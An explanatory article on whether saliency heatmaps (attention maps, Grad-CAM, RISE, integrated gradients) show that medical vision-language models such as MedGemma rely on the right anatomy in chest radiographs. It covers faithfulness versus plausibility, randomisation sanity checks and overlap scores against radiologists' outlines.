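# Do saliency heatmaps show that a medical vision-language model is looking at the right anatomy?

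## What grounding means and why heatmaps are used to check it

A medical vision-language model takes a medical image and some text, and returns either a score for how well the two match or new text. Suppose a doctor gives the model a chest X-ray and asks whether the heart is enlarged. The model answers "the heart is enlarged", and the screen also shows a copy of the X-ray with a transparent colour overlay, blue nearly everywhere and red over the heart. This overlay, called a heatmap, scores each area of the image for its supposed importance to the output. A doctor who sees the red patch will easily conclude that the answer came from the size of the heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, start from almost the same example and object that a reassuring heatmap is not yet evidence for that conclusion.

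An answer is grounded if it depends on the image evidence for the finding or structure it names. Some researchers use the word more loosely, for any model that attaches an image region to a phrase, whether or not the region influenced the phrase. People tend to take the red patch on a heatmap as a sign of grounding in the strict sense.

A finding is something a radiologist reports in an image, such as a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) or an enlarged heart. As a rule of thumb, the heart's shadow on a standard frontal radiograph should take up less than about half the width of the chest. Part of the evidence for an enlarged heart therefore lies at the ribs, so it is not obvious that a good heatmap should highlight only the heart. Reports also often note that a finding is absent. A sample report in *Multi-modal Understanding and Generation for Medical Images and Text via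 Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) includes the lines "Borderline heart size, similar. No pneumothorax." It is hard to say which part of the image a heatmap should highlight for a missing pneumothorax.

Vision-language models come in two kinds. A matching model turns the image into one vector (a list of numbers) and the text into another, and scores how close the two are. To get a diagnosis out of it, a researcher scores the radiograph against "enlarged heart" and against "normal heart" and takes the higher. CheXzero and BiomedCLIP work this way. A generating model, such as LLaVA-Med or MedGemma, produces text. It cuts the image into small squares called patches, represents each patch by a vector, and passes these vectors along with the question to a language model, which outputs the answer one word (strictly, one word fragment) at a time. The probability of a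 whole report R, given an image I, is then a product over its words:

$$p(R \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(r_t \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{t-1}, I)$$

Each word r_t depends on the image and on every word before it, and the earlier words can largely determine what comes next. For example, radiology reports have only a few common continuations after "the heart is", so a model trained on many thousands of reports can produce one using little or no information from the image.

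### Four claims behind one red patch

Readers use the red patch over the heart to support four different claims, and each needs its own test.

The most modest claim about a heatmap is overlap, meaning that its hot part coincides with the outline a radiologist would draw around the heart (the marked region). Checking this requires the outline and some arithmetic. A bigger claim is that the heatmap is faithful, meaning that it highlights the areas on which the model's output depends. The radiologist's outline does not show this, because it records what the radiologist considers relevant. A researcher has to alter the image, for instance by hiding part of it and recording how the output changes, which is called occlusion. A third claim concerns image use, the degree to which the answer changes when the image changes and the question stays the same. Researchers can test this without a heatmap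 by substituting a blank picture or another patient's radiograph. Some readers also take the hot area as a sign that the answer is right and the patient's heart is enlarged, which only a reference diagnosis can confirm.

In all the invented cases below, the model has answered that the heart is enlarged. In each of the first four cases, exactly one of the claims is true.

| Invented case | Warm area matches the heart | Heatmap is faithful | Answer depends on the image | Answer is right |
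|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives this answer for every radiograph. The map is red over the heart. The heart is normal. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The model gives this answer for every radiograph. The map has no warm area. The heart is normal. | No | Yes | No | No |
| The answer depends on a "portable" label in the corner. The map is red over the shoulder. The heart is normal. | No | No | Yes | No |
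| The model gives this answer for every radiograph. The map is red over the shoulder. The heart is enlarged. | No | No | No | Yes |
| The answer depends on the "portable" label. The map is red over the heart. The heart is enlarged. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The answer depends on the heart. The map is red over the heart. The heart is enlarged. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If nothing in the image affects the model's answer, a faithful heatmap has no warm area. A warm area in a faithful map therefore implies that the answer depends on the image, so the claim that a map is faithful is not fully independent of the claim that the answer depends on the image.

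The doctor sees the heart marked in red on the heatmap in three of the six cases: when the model gives the same answer to everything, when its answer depends on the corner label, and when its answer depends on the heart. Learning afterwards that the diagnosis was right would not help her tell whether the answer depended on the label or the heart.

Real models show similar mismatches. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested several on chest radiographs and found that one of them, LLaVA-RAD, barely used the image. Versions of MedGemma did use it, but their attention (the weights with which a model combines information from patches and words) showed a weak tendency to be lower on the patches that changed the answer when hidden.

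The most common confusion about heatmaps is between plausibility and faithfulness. A heatmap is plausible if it highlights what a clinician would expect to see highlighted, and faithful if it highlights what the output depends on. Durak, Aktas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for practising radiologists, point out that a map can have either property without the other. For example, some older image classifiers, which output a diagnosis and no text, detected pneumothorax from the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heatmap for such a classifier would highlight the drain and so look implausible. Durak and colleagues worry more about maps that are plausible but unfaithful, because nobody can distinguish them by eye from maps that are both plausible and faithful. *MedXplain-VQA* (2025), which presents a system for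 answering questions about medical images, makes the same point about attention maps and adds that most such systems do nothing to ensure that the region they highlight matches the region that influenced the answer.

Overlap puts a number on plausibility. It is no closer to faithfulness for being a number.

### The case for using heatmaps anyway

Heatmaps are easy to produce because they don't require hand-drawn labels. Radiologists have to mark regions one image at a time, so marked images are scarce. MIMIC-CXR, a public collection from a Boston hospital, contains 377,110 chest radiographs with reports, whereas Sadanandan and Behzadan had 637 cases with boxes from one collection and 643 with finer outlines from another. Anyone with access to the model's internals can compute a heatmap for any image, including a new radiograph that no one has yet described. Heatmaps are also quick to read.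 Durak and colleagues suggest that they suit radiologists particularly well because they keep the spatial context of the finding, unlike a list of feature scores.

The strongest argument for heatmaps is that a model can get the right answers by using shortcuts, which accuracy alone cannot reveal. Durak and colleagues collect cases of image classifiers that scored well for bad reasons: classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19 relied on traces of portable imaging and on habits of particular hospitals, and mammography models relied on the look of one manufacturer's images. A model like that fails when it moves to a hospital where the cue is absent. A heatmap that highlights the corner of the film might expose the problem before the move, while accuracy figures from the original hospital could not. *MEDIC-AD* (2026), which introduces a medical vision-language model, cites a further advantage for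 such models. Researchers can compute a map for a single word of the output and connect that word to an area of the image, which helps them audit the model and trace its errors.

This is a good argument for looking at heatmaps, but it is stronger when a map looks wrong than when it looks right. A highlight in an absurd place is a reason to investigate, and a false alarm only wastes some time. When the highlight is in a sensible place, readers may be tempted to stop investigating. Even the alarm depends on the map being somewhat faithful, because an unfaithful map can highlight the corner of the film when the model's answer depended on the heart.

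### How researchers use them

Papers that introduce new models often use heatmaps to reassure readers. Moon and colleagues built MedViLL, a single network that can both match radiographs with reports and generate reports. They trained it on 89,395 frontal radiographs from MIMIC-CXR and their reports, with no regions marked on the images. To examine what the network had learned about how words relate to image areas, they overlaid its attention weights on radiographs. They concluded, and one cardiologist confirmed, that it could "well attend to the disease-discriminatory regions written in the reports".

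Moon and colleagues do not state in the text how many images the cardiologist judged, and they give no overlap score. They were far more careful with their other results, repeating the measurement on 30 random resamples and running significance tests for every task. A cardiologist can confirm by eye only that a map is plausible. But Moon and colleagues also suggest that the model could explain its learned representations to users in real deployment, which would require the maps to be faithful.

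Their diagnosis task also illustrates why image use must be tested separately. The model received each radiograph with its report, and a labelling program had extracted the correct diagnoses from that same report, so the model could have scored well using the words alone. A variant that the researchers had pre-trained with all attention between image and words blocked matched this model on MIMIC-CXR (both scored 0.980, where 1 is perfect), but scored far below it on a second collection.

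Shi, Cen and colleagues (2024) draw a firmer conclusion from their heatmaps in *Multimodal Large Language Model driven Radiology Report Generation with Clinical Knowledge Enhancement*. Their report generator combines the radiograph with written descriptions of 29 anatomical regions and extracts a set of image features for each region. GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, wrote the descriptions, and the one for the heart includes the rule about half the width of the chest. Shi and colleagues overlaid the attention from the extraction step on radiographs with boxes around the true regions, reported that the two "basically overlap", and took this as proof that the model focuses on the intended anatomy, but they give no overlap score. They also computed gradient-based heatmaps (Grad-CAM) on the 3,858 cases in the MIMIC-CXR test set, and they state that the model consistently attends to the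 relevant anatomy when it generates key medical terms. They illustrate this with one successful report and one partial failure.

In the failed case, the heatmap missed the correct anatomy. Shi and colleagues say a white vertical line, possibly the edge of a trauma board, distracted the model. They may well be right, but they don't describe testing this by painting out the line and generating the report again.

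Another problem with the attention maps is that they come from the step that extracts features, and several more stages of processing follow before the report is finished. Even perfect overlap at the extraction step would not show which features the report drew on. Shi and colleagues have better evidence that the region features matter: when they removed them, the F1 score for clinical findings (a combined measure of wrong and missed findings, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.539 to 0.492. A clinician also scored 200 of the generated reports and gave them 8.6 out of 10 on average. But the F1 result is an average over many cases, and the clinician's scores measure whether the reports are right, so neither shows that a particular heatmap is reliable.

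Bose, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation*, use attention maps to explain mistakes. Their method, VALOR, further trains an existing generative model, LLaVA-Med, by rewarding accurate reports that fit the image. For two radiographs, they compare the attention of the original model, VALOR without its image-based stage, and full VALOR. They write that the original model's attention misses the lung and that this led it to report no abnormality. Without the image-based stage, VALOR's attention reaches the relevant area but also falls on the left lung and the bottom of the image. Full VALOR's attention concentrates on the right lung, and its report correctly lists opacity, atelectasis (collapse of part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

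Two sets of heatmaps cannot show that attention in the wrong place caused the wrong report. Further training changed both the model's attention and its wording, and the two could shift together even if the highlighted patches had no influence on the words. Bose and colleagues did not measure the maps against marked regions, and they report no test in which they hid the right lung to see whether "consolidation" dropped out of the report. Their scores do indicate, independently of the heatmaps, that the reports improved. On MIMIC-CXR, F1 for clinical findings was 61.9 out of 100 without the image-based stage and 63.7 with it.

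None of these researchers was unusually careless by the standards of their field. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between January 2016 and January 2021, when image classifiers dominated. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one formally measured how good its explanations were.

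## How a heatmap is computed from a vision-language model

The word "heatmap" can refer to at least eight calculations, and two of them can produce quite different pictures from the same model, radiograph and answer. Depending on the method, a colour may represent the similarity between an image patch and a phrase, a weight inside the network, or an estimate of how the output would change if something else changed.

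### Similarity and cross-attention

The simplest heatmap comes from matching models. Many medical ones follow the design of CLIP, a general-purpose model whose score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, write the score as

$$S = \frac{F_I \cdot F_T}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

where F_I is the vector for the whole image and F_T the vector for the text. The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A similarity map repeats the calculation with the vector p_i of each patch in place of F_I:

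$$s_i = \frac{p_i \cdot F_T}{\|p_i\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

A warm patch is therefore one whose vector resembles the vector for "enlarged heart", but it did not necessarily raise the score. CLIP builds F_I from an extra vector, the class token, which collects information from the patches layer by layer, and the final patch vectors are not used in the score. Zhao and colleagues also report that in CLIP, background patches often match the text better than patches of the object the text names. Some later methods fix this by adding trained layers or changing the network's structure, but the map then no longer comes from exactly the model that gave the score.

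Some matching models contain a further module in which the text draws information from the patches, and its weights give a cross-attention map. The text supplies a query vector q, and each patch supplies a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. With d entries in the query, the weight of patch i and the module's output are

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

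The heatmap displays the attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. Unlike similarities, these weights are used to compute the output. But each weight is multiplied by a value vector, so a patch with a large weight adds almost nothing to the sum if its value vector is close to zero. In *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) advise against relying on attention alone because the weights leave out the values and all the other layers. Similarity maps and attention maps are still standard, and Luo, Shu and colleagues (2025) used both in *XBENCH* to compare seven CLIP-style models on chest radiographs.

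### Attention in generating models

In most generating models the patches and the words form one sequence, and at each layer every position draws on the positions before it, using the same formula for the weights. Networks built from such layers are called transformers. The usual heatmap starts from the last text token (a token is a word, a word fragment or a formatting marker), because the model predicts the first word of the answer from that position. Each layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, called heads. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, average the weights α from the last token to the patches over the H heads of layer ℓ:

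$$A^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha^{\ell,h}$$

They then arrange the numbers in a square, one per patch. Sadanandan and Behzadan average once more, over layers 10 to 20 of MedGemma's 34:

$$A = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{\ell=10}^{20} A^{\ell}$$

This map includes only direct connections between the last token and the image patches. Information can also reach the answer indirectly. For example, the word "heart" in the question might draw on the patches over the heart in layer 5, and the last token might draw on the word "heart" in layer 15. If the last token places no weight on those patches in any layer, the map stays blue there even though information from them has reached the answer.

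Attention rollout tries to include the indirect routes. It takes the full table of weights at each layer, from every position to every other, averaged over heads. It mixes this table with the identity matrix I (because each position also keeps its own vector from one layer to the next) and multiplies the tables together:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{L}\,\tilde{A}^{L-1}\cdots\tilde{A}^{1}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{full}}^{\ell} + I\right)$$

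The multiplication in attention rollout adds up the weight along every possible route from a patch to the last token (or, in CLIP, to the class token). It still leaves out the value vectors and which answer the model gave. CLIP is a matching model whose image network never receives the text, so a given radiograph gets the same rollout map for "enlarged heart" as for "broken rib". In a generating model, the question can change the weights, but the map doesn't separate patches that supported "yes" from those that supported "no".

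### Methods that use gradients

A gradient measures how fast one number changes when another changes slightly. The methods in this group start from an output number y. For a matching model, y is the matching score. For a generating model, the analyst must choose y, for example the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

Gradient times attention multiplies each weight by the effect that a slight increase in it would have on y, and drops the negative products:

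$$E_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \max\left(0,\; \alpha_i^{h}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_i^{h}}\right)$$

A patch scores highly only if its attention weight is large and increasing that weight would favour the answer. This makes the map specific to an answer, unlike a rollout map. Some versions also accumulate the result across layers.

Researchers developed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, the architecture of most older image classifiers. Such a network slides small filters across the image and produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that keeps the layout of the image. In the form given by Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman (2024), in *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques*, with A^k for the k-th feature map and Z for its number of cells,

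$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Grad-CAM first finds how much each feature favours the output, averaged over the whole image, then colours the cells where the favourable features are strong. It works poorly on CLIP. CLIP's final patch vectors don't affect the score, so their gradients are zero, and Zhao and colleagues had to use the previous layer. Even there, the maps highlighted points unrelated to the text. Their method, Grad-ECLIP, instead uses the value vectors, weighting each entry by its gradient. It also weights each patch by a softened version of its attention weight, because CLIP's raw attention weights are concentrated on very few patches.

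Integrated gradients works on pixels. It compares the image x with a baseline image x′, often plain black, and adds up the gradients along a straight path between them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define it as

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial y\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where α here runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The numbers for all pixels sum to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline, so each number is a pixel's share of that difference, positive or negative. The choice of baseline is awkward in radiology. Air looks dark on a chest radiograph, and a pneumothorax is air. With a black baseline the factor (x_i − x′_i) is close to zero for dark pixels, so the air of the pneumothorax gets a score near zero unless the gradient there is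 very large.

### Random masking

RISE needs nothing from inside the model. It hides random parts of the image, records the output, and repeats this many times. If M_n is the n-th mask (1 where the image is visible, 0 where it is hidden) and each area is visible with probability p, the score of an area u over N masks is

$$S_u = \frac{1}{N p}\sum_{n=1}^{N} M_n(u)\; y(I \odot M_n)$$

This is approximately the average output over the masks that left u visible. If hiding parts of the image doesn't change the output, the average is the same everywhere and the map is flat. Sadanandan and Behzadan got nearly flat maps from MedGemma, because its output barely changed under random masks, even with 1,500 masks.

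Masking takes more computing time because the model must run repeatedly. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 masks for each image and 256 for each text, or about 2,300 runs of a CLIP model for one pair, which took 7.8 seconds on their hardware. Liu and colleagues, who had about 28,000 questions and eight medical models to examine, chose attention partly because it required no gradients or repeated runs. However, attention weights are not available from some models, including CheXagent, a specialist chest X-ray model. Drawing a last-token map for CheXagent therefore requires changing the software.

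| Method | Model it suits | What the number for one area measures | Runs per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Matching | Resemblance between the patch vector and the text vector | 1 |
| Cross-attention | Models with a module in which text draws on patches | Weight of the patch in a weighted sum | 1 |
| Last-token attention | Generating | Average direct weight from the position before the answer | 1 |
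| Attention rollout | Any transformer | Weight along all routes through the layers, whatever the answer | 1 |
| Gradient times attention | Any transformer with access to gradients | Weight, multiplied by the effect of raising it slightly | 1, plus gradients |
| Grad-CAM | Convolutional networks | Strength of features that favour the output on average | 1, plus gradients |
| Integrated gradients | Any model with access to gradients | A pixel's share of the change in output from the baseline | Often dozens, plus gradients |
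| RISE | Any model that returns a score | Average output when the area is visible | Hundreds or thousands |

### What a 16×16 grid can resolve

MedGemma passes 256 patch vectors to its language model, so its attention maps are 16×16 grids of numbers. Sadanandan and Behzadan enlarged these maps to 224×224 pixels to compare them with radiologists' outlines, so each number covers 14×14 pixels. Software usually interpolates between neighbouring cells during the enlargement, which creates smooth edges that can be mistaken for anatomical detail.

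A realistic full-size radiograph covers 43×43 centimetres with 3,000×3,000 pixels, so one cell of the grid covers about 188×188 of those pixels, or 2.7×2.7 centimetres of the patient. A round nodule 1 centimetre across fills about a ninth of a cell. The heatmap can colour that cell red, but it cannot show where in the cell the nodule is, what shape it has, or whether the model used the nodule or a rib crossing the same cell. As a rough rule, the heatmap cannot resolve a lesion smaller than 2.7 centimetres, and a lesion must span several cells, or at least 5 centimetres, before the heatmap can show anything of its shape. Two small lesions appear as separate spots only if at least one cooler cell lies between them. A shallow pneumothorax is even harder to locate, because it may be a strip of air a few millimetres wide along the chest wall, and each cell on that strip also contains ribs, muscle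 and lung.

The model does not necessarily have the same limit as the heatmap. It may take in an image at a much higher resolution than 224×224 and then compress it to 256 vectors, so the answer can depend on fine detail that the heatmap cannot show.

To save memory, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model, with a coarser 8×8 grid, where each cell would cover 5.4 centimetres of the same patient. DenseNet-121, a common image classifier, has an even coarser final grid of 7×7 for a 224-pixel image. Integrated gradients gives one number per pixel, but the result tends to be scattered dots rather than an outline.

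The model's layers mix information between patches, so by the later layers a patch vector also contains information from other patches. The heatmap still colours the patch's original place in the grid, even though the information the vector contributes may have come from elsewhere in the chest.

### The analyst's choices

Computing a heatmap requires choosing which of the model's layers to use. Sadanandan and Behzadan averaged the middle layers, then repeated their overlap measurement on nine groups of layers and found the same weak result, so their conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. For the example images in their paper, Liu and colleagues displayed the layer whose attention best fitted the boxes that experts had marked. This is fair for their purpose, because they wanted to show that even the best-fitting layer fits poorly. The same procedure would be misleading in a product brochure,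 because it selects the heatmap that best matches the correct answer. It is also impossible for a new patient, whose radiograph has no expert-marked box.

Averaging over heads can hide a strong connection. For example, in a layer with eight heads, one head might put a weight of 0.40 on a patch over the heart while the other seven put 0.01 there. The average is about 0.06, so a patch on which all eight heads put 0.07 looks hotter. A map of the first head alone would highlight the heart and a map of any other head would not, though both would be accurate. With dozens of layers and several heads in each, an analyst who searches long enough can probably find a head that highlights almost any structure.

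The heatmap also depends on which text token it is computed from. In many chat models, the last token before the answer is a marker that opens the model's turn, not a word of the question. An analyst can instead compute the map at a later point, for instance when the model is about to produce "enlarged" after "the heart is". By then "heart" is already in the text, so the map may highlight the heart because of that word rather than anything related to the heart's size.

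Software usually rescales a heatmap so that its lowest value is blue and its highest is red, which guarantees a red area even if all 256 values are nearly equal. A RISE map that is flat apart from random noise will therefore have red spots after rescaling. A threshold at the 90th percentile, which Sadanandan and Behzadan used for their overlap scores, always selects the hottest 26 or so patches, about a tenth of the image. Only a map with no warm area would warn a doctor that the model made no use of the image, and neither procedure can produce one.

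Luo and colleagues report scores from two methods. The first colours everything above 0.5 on the rescaled map. The second tries every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that best fits the marked regions. The second method gives an upper limit on how well the maps could fit those regions, but a hospital couldn't use it on an unmarked image.

### Patches that always draw attention

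Raw attention maps often have a few bright patches in odd places, such as a corner or an empty strip of background, and these patches stay bright when the question changes. Researchers call them attention sinks. They may arise partly because the weights of a head must sum to one, even when nothing in the sequence is useful to it. Training can give a few positions key vectors that match almost any query and value vectors close to zero, so that those positions absorb the excess weight but barely affect the result. A second explanation is that a network may use patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. In that case the weight may matter to the answer, but the patch's location doesn't show where in the image the information came from. The background patches in CLIP that match the text better than the object does would fit this explanation.

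Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by comparing each map with a reference map, which they compute from the same image with the prompt "Write a general description of the image." The simplest way to compare them is to divide one map by the other, patch by patch. Here are some invented weights for four patches.

| Patch | Weight for "Is the heart enlarged?" | Weight for the generic prompt | Ratio |
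|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corner | 0.1200 | 0.1250 | 0.96 |
| Edge of the heart | 0.0120 | 0.0060 | 2.00 |
| Base of the lung | 0.0080 | 0.0080 | 1.00 |
| Shoulder | 0.0009 | 0.0003 | 3.00 |

On the raw map, the corner is red and everything else is blue. After dividing by the weights from the general description prompt, the corner fades and the heart shows a warmer color, but the highest value is now at the shoulder, where two tiny weights happen to differ by a factor of three. Division also changes what the map means. A general description of a chest radiograph will often mention the heart, so a model might place a lot of weight on the heart for both prompts. The ratio there would then be close to one, and the heart would look irrelevant to a question about its size.

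### Scrambling the weights

A heatmap meant to explain a trained model should change if the model loses what it learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 on image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. If the heatmap barely changes, it can't depend much on what the model learned.

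Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps. The maps from both failed methods showed no change however much of the network was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Such a map looks convincing for a photograph of a bird because the edges in the photograph coincide with the bird.

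With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized. The signs of the pixel scores, which separate evidence for a class from evidence against it, had become unrelated to the original ones, but people who inspected the map by eye would have missed the difference. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the labels no longer matched the images. The integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits still showed the shapes of the digits.

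Arun, Gaw and colleagues applied the first test to radiology, again with image classifiers, in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020; journal version 2021). They examined eight methods on chest radiographs with pneumothorax or pneumonia. A method passed if its map from the scrambled network was less similar to the original than two randomly chosen patients' maps were to each other on average. Five of the eight methods failed for pneumothorax and two for pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, overlapped best with the marked regions but failed the test on both collections, showing little dependence on what the network had learned.

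Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed in the study by Adebayo and colleagues but passed in the one by Arun and colleagues, while plain gradients had the opposite results, at least for pneumothorax. Both teams used the Inception v3 network, so the architecture is unlikely to explain the difference. The pass mark may partly explain it, because gradient maps are so noisy that two patients' maps hardly resemble each other, which leaves the scrambled map little room to score lower. Grad-CAM passed in both studies, but it is a method for convolutional networks, so these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on a transformer.

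The result of the scrambling test can depend on how similarity is measured. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applies the test to a transformer that classifies medical images. The model's built-in heatmaps before and after scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which on its own looks like a clear failure, but the hottest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give (0.10). Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, two maps of 256 patches, each with 26 hot patches of value 1.5 and a value of 1 everywhere else, have a cosine of 0.98 even if they share no hot patches. In *qZACH-ViT*, maps from RISE and from a gradient version of rollout also kept a cosine close to 1 while the ranking of their patches deteriorated.

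Other details of the test can affect the result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly selected layers and ignores the sign of the correlation between the two maps, so a map whose hot and cold areas had exactly swapped would count as unchanged. *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because some of the input's structure survives the scrambling. Its own "full" randomisation of a transformer leaves the learned query, key and value weights in place. Those weights help determine the attention, so an attention map could change little under such a procedure for that reason alone.

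There is much less evidence for vision-language models. Wang and colleagues ran the randomisation test on a CLIP model fine-tuned on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR, using their own heatmap method. The method adds noise inside the network and finds which positions can become noisy without weakening the match between image and text. The maps changed as more of the model was randomised, which they counted as a pass. But they show this with example pictures rather than a similarity score, and they did not run the test on the five methods they compared theirs with. No randomisation test from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover the attention maps of a generative medical model.

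Attention maps might pass randomisation tests quite easily, since attention weights come directly from learned parameters and should change when those parameters are scrambled. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of heatmap methods, calls these tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing would prove little, because a last-token map that changes completely under scrambling can still give its highest score to an attention sink that adds nothing to the answer.

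## How well heatmaps match the findings radiologists marked

Overlap scores compare a heatmap with the box or outline a radiologist has drawn around a finding. They measure only plausibility, but a heatmap that fails even this test gives a doctor no reason for reassurance.

### Four overlap scores

The simplest score is the pointing game, which counts a hit if the hottest point of the heatmap lies inside the marked region. The score for a collection of images is the percentage of hits. The rest of the map has no effect, so a map that is almost as hot over the wrong lung can still count as a hit.

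Two other scores compare areas. The researcher picks a threshold, and the cells at or above it form the hot area B. If R is the marked region and the vertical bars count cells,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap R|}{|B \cup R|}, \qquad \mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|B \cap R|}{|B| + |R|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area B and R share, divided by the area at least one of them covers. Dice divides the shared area by the average of their areas. Both scores are 0 when the areas don't overlap and 1 when they coincide. For any partial overlap, Dice is higher than IoU. For example, the same overlap gives a Dice of 0.5 and an IoU of about 0.33.

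The fourth score needs no threshold. It is the share of the map's total heat that falls inside the marked region, with h_i for the heat in cell i:

$$\mathrm{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} h_i}{\sum_{i} h_i}$$

In an invented example on a 16×16 grid, a radiologist draws a box around an enlarged heart. The box is 5 by 6 cells, or about 13 by 16 centimetres on a full-size film, and covers 30 of the 256 cells. The heatmap puts 20% of its heat inside the box and 80% outside, and 10 of its 26 hottest cells are inside. A uniform map would put 30/256, or 11.7%, of its heat inside the same box, so 20% is only 1.7 times chance.

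| Score | The invented heatmap | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | 11.7% of random points hit |
| IoU, 26 hottest cells | 0.22 | About 0.06 |
| Dice, 26 hottest cells | 0.36 | About 0.11 |
| Share of heat in the box | 20% | 11.7% |

The chance level depends on the size of the region. If the radiologist had marked a nodule that fills one cell, 20% of the heat in that cell would be 51 times the chance level. An overlap score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the size of the region, and an average over large and small findings has the same problem.

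### Control regions

A heatmap can score well above the chance level calculated from area without using any information about the patient. For example, a red spot printed slightly below the centre of every radiograph would land inside nearly every box around an enlarged heart, because the heart is in nearly the same place on every frontal film. The spot might score over 90% in the pointing game, against a chance level of about 12% by area. It would do badly on nodules, which can be anywhere in the lungs, so high scores are least informative for large central findings.

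Researchers can look for such effects by scoring the same map against a region where the finding isn't. Sadanandan and Behzadan used shifted and randomly placed boxes, and found that MedGemma's attention covered the true boxes less than it covered any of these controls. Choosing the control region takes some care. In an experiment that hid parts of the image, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) mirrored the radiologists' boxes across the midline of the chest, so a box on the left lung became a box of the same size and height on the right. Where the mirrored box would overlap the original, as it does for the heart, the paper moved the box along the same side instead. It placed 11 of the 452 boxes in a corner because they were too large for either move. This way of placing control boxes would also suit an overlap test.

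A shifted box would not detect the problem with the printed red spot, though, because the spot lies inside the true heart box and outside the shifted one, so it would score much higher on the true box. A stricter control compares the heatmap with another patient's mark for the same finding. The red spot scores just as well on the wrong patient's heart as on the right one's, which shows that it contains no information about either patient.

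### Choosing the threshold afterwards

Searching for the best threshold, as Luo and colleagues did, raises IoU and Dice even for a map that contains no information. In the invented example, 26 hot cells scattered at random have a Dice of about 0.11 with the 30-cell box. Lowering the threshold to zero makes the whole image hot, so the hot area contains the entire box and Dice nearly doubles to 60/286, or 0.21.

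One fair way to choose a threshold is to tune it on one set of marked images and report the score on a separate set. Another is to use a rule that depends only on the map, such as Otsu's method, which splits the map's values into the two most distinct groups.

### Image classifiers against radiologists

The standard reference point is a study of image classifiers, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022). The study tested seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, on three network architectures. It combined 30 trained networks of each kind to make the predictions and maps as good as possible.

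Saporta and colleagues had two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outline findings on radiographs from CheXpert, a public collection. The test set had 668 radiographs from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined ten findings on the same films and marked the most representative point for each, so that their work and the heatmaps could both be scored against the first two radiologists' outlines. Saporta and colleagues released a further 234 images with 643 outlines as CheXlocalize, a dataset that later researchers have used to test vision-language models.

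Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but it was worse than the radiologists. Its IoU was on average 24% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 18% to 30%), and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29% lower (23% to 36%). The radiologists' hit rate was higher on seven of the ten findings by a statistically significant margin, and the differences on the other three were not significant.

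The IoU results were more mixed. The heatmaps scored significantly lower than the radiologists on five findings but significantly higher on atelectasis and consolidation. For consolidation, their IoU was more than twice that of the radiologists, probably because it is hard to say where a hazy area ends. Even the radiologists' best average IoU, for enlarged hearts, was only 0.72. Two experts can agree that there is a consolidation in the right lower lung and still draw different outlines, so a low IoU does not always mean that the heatmap is in the wrong place. The pointing game is fairer in this respect, and the radiologists hit the outline more than 90% of the time on four findings, including pneumothorax and enlarged hearts.

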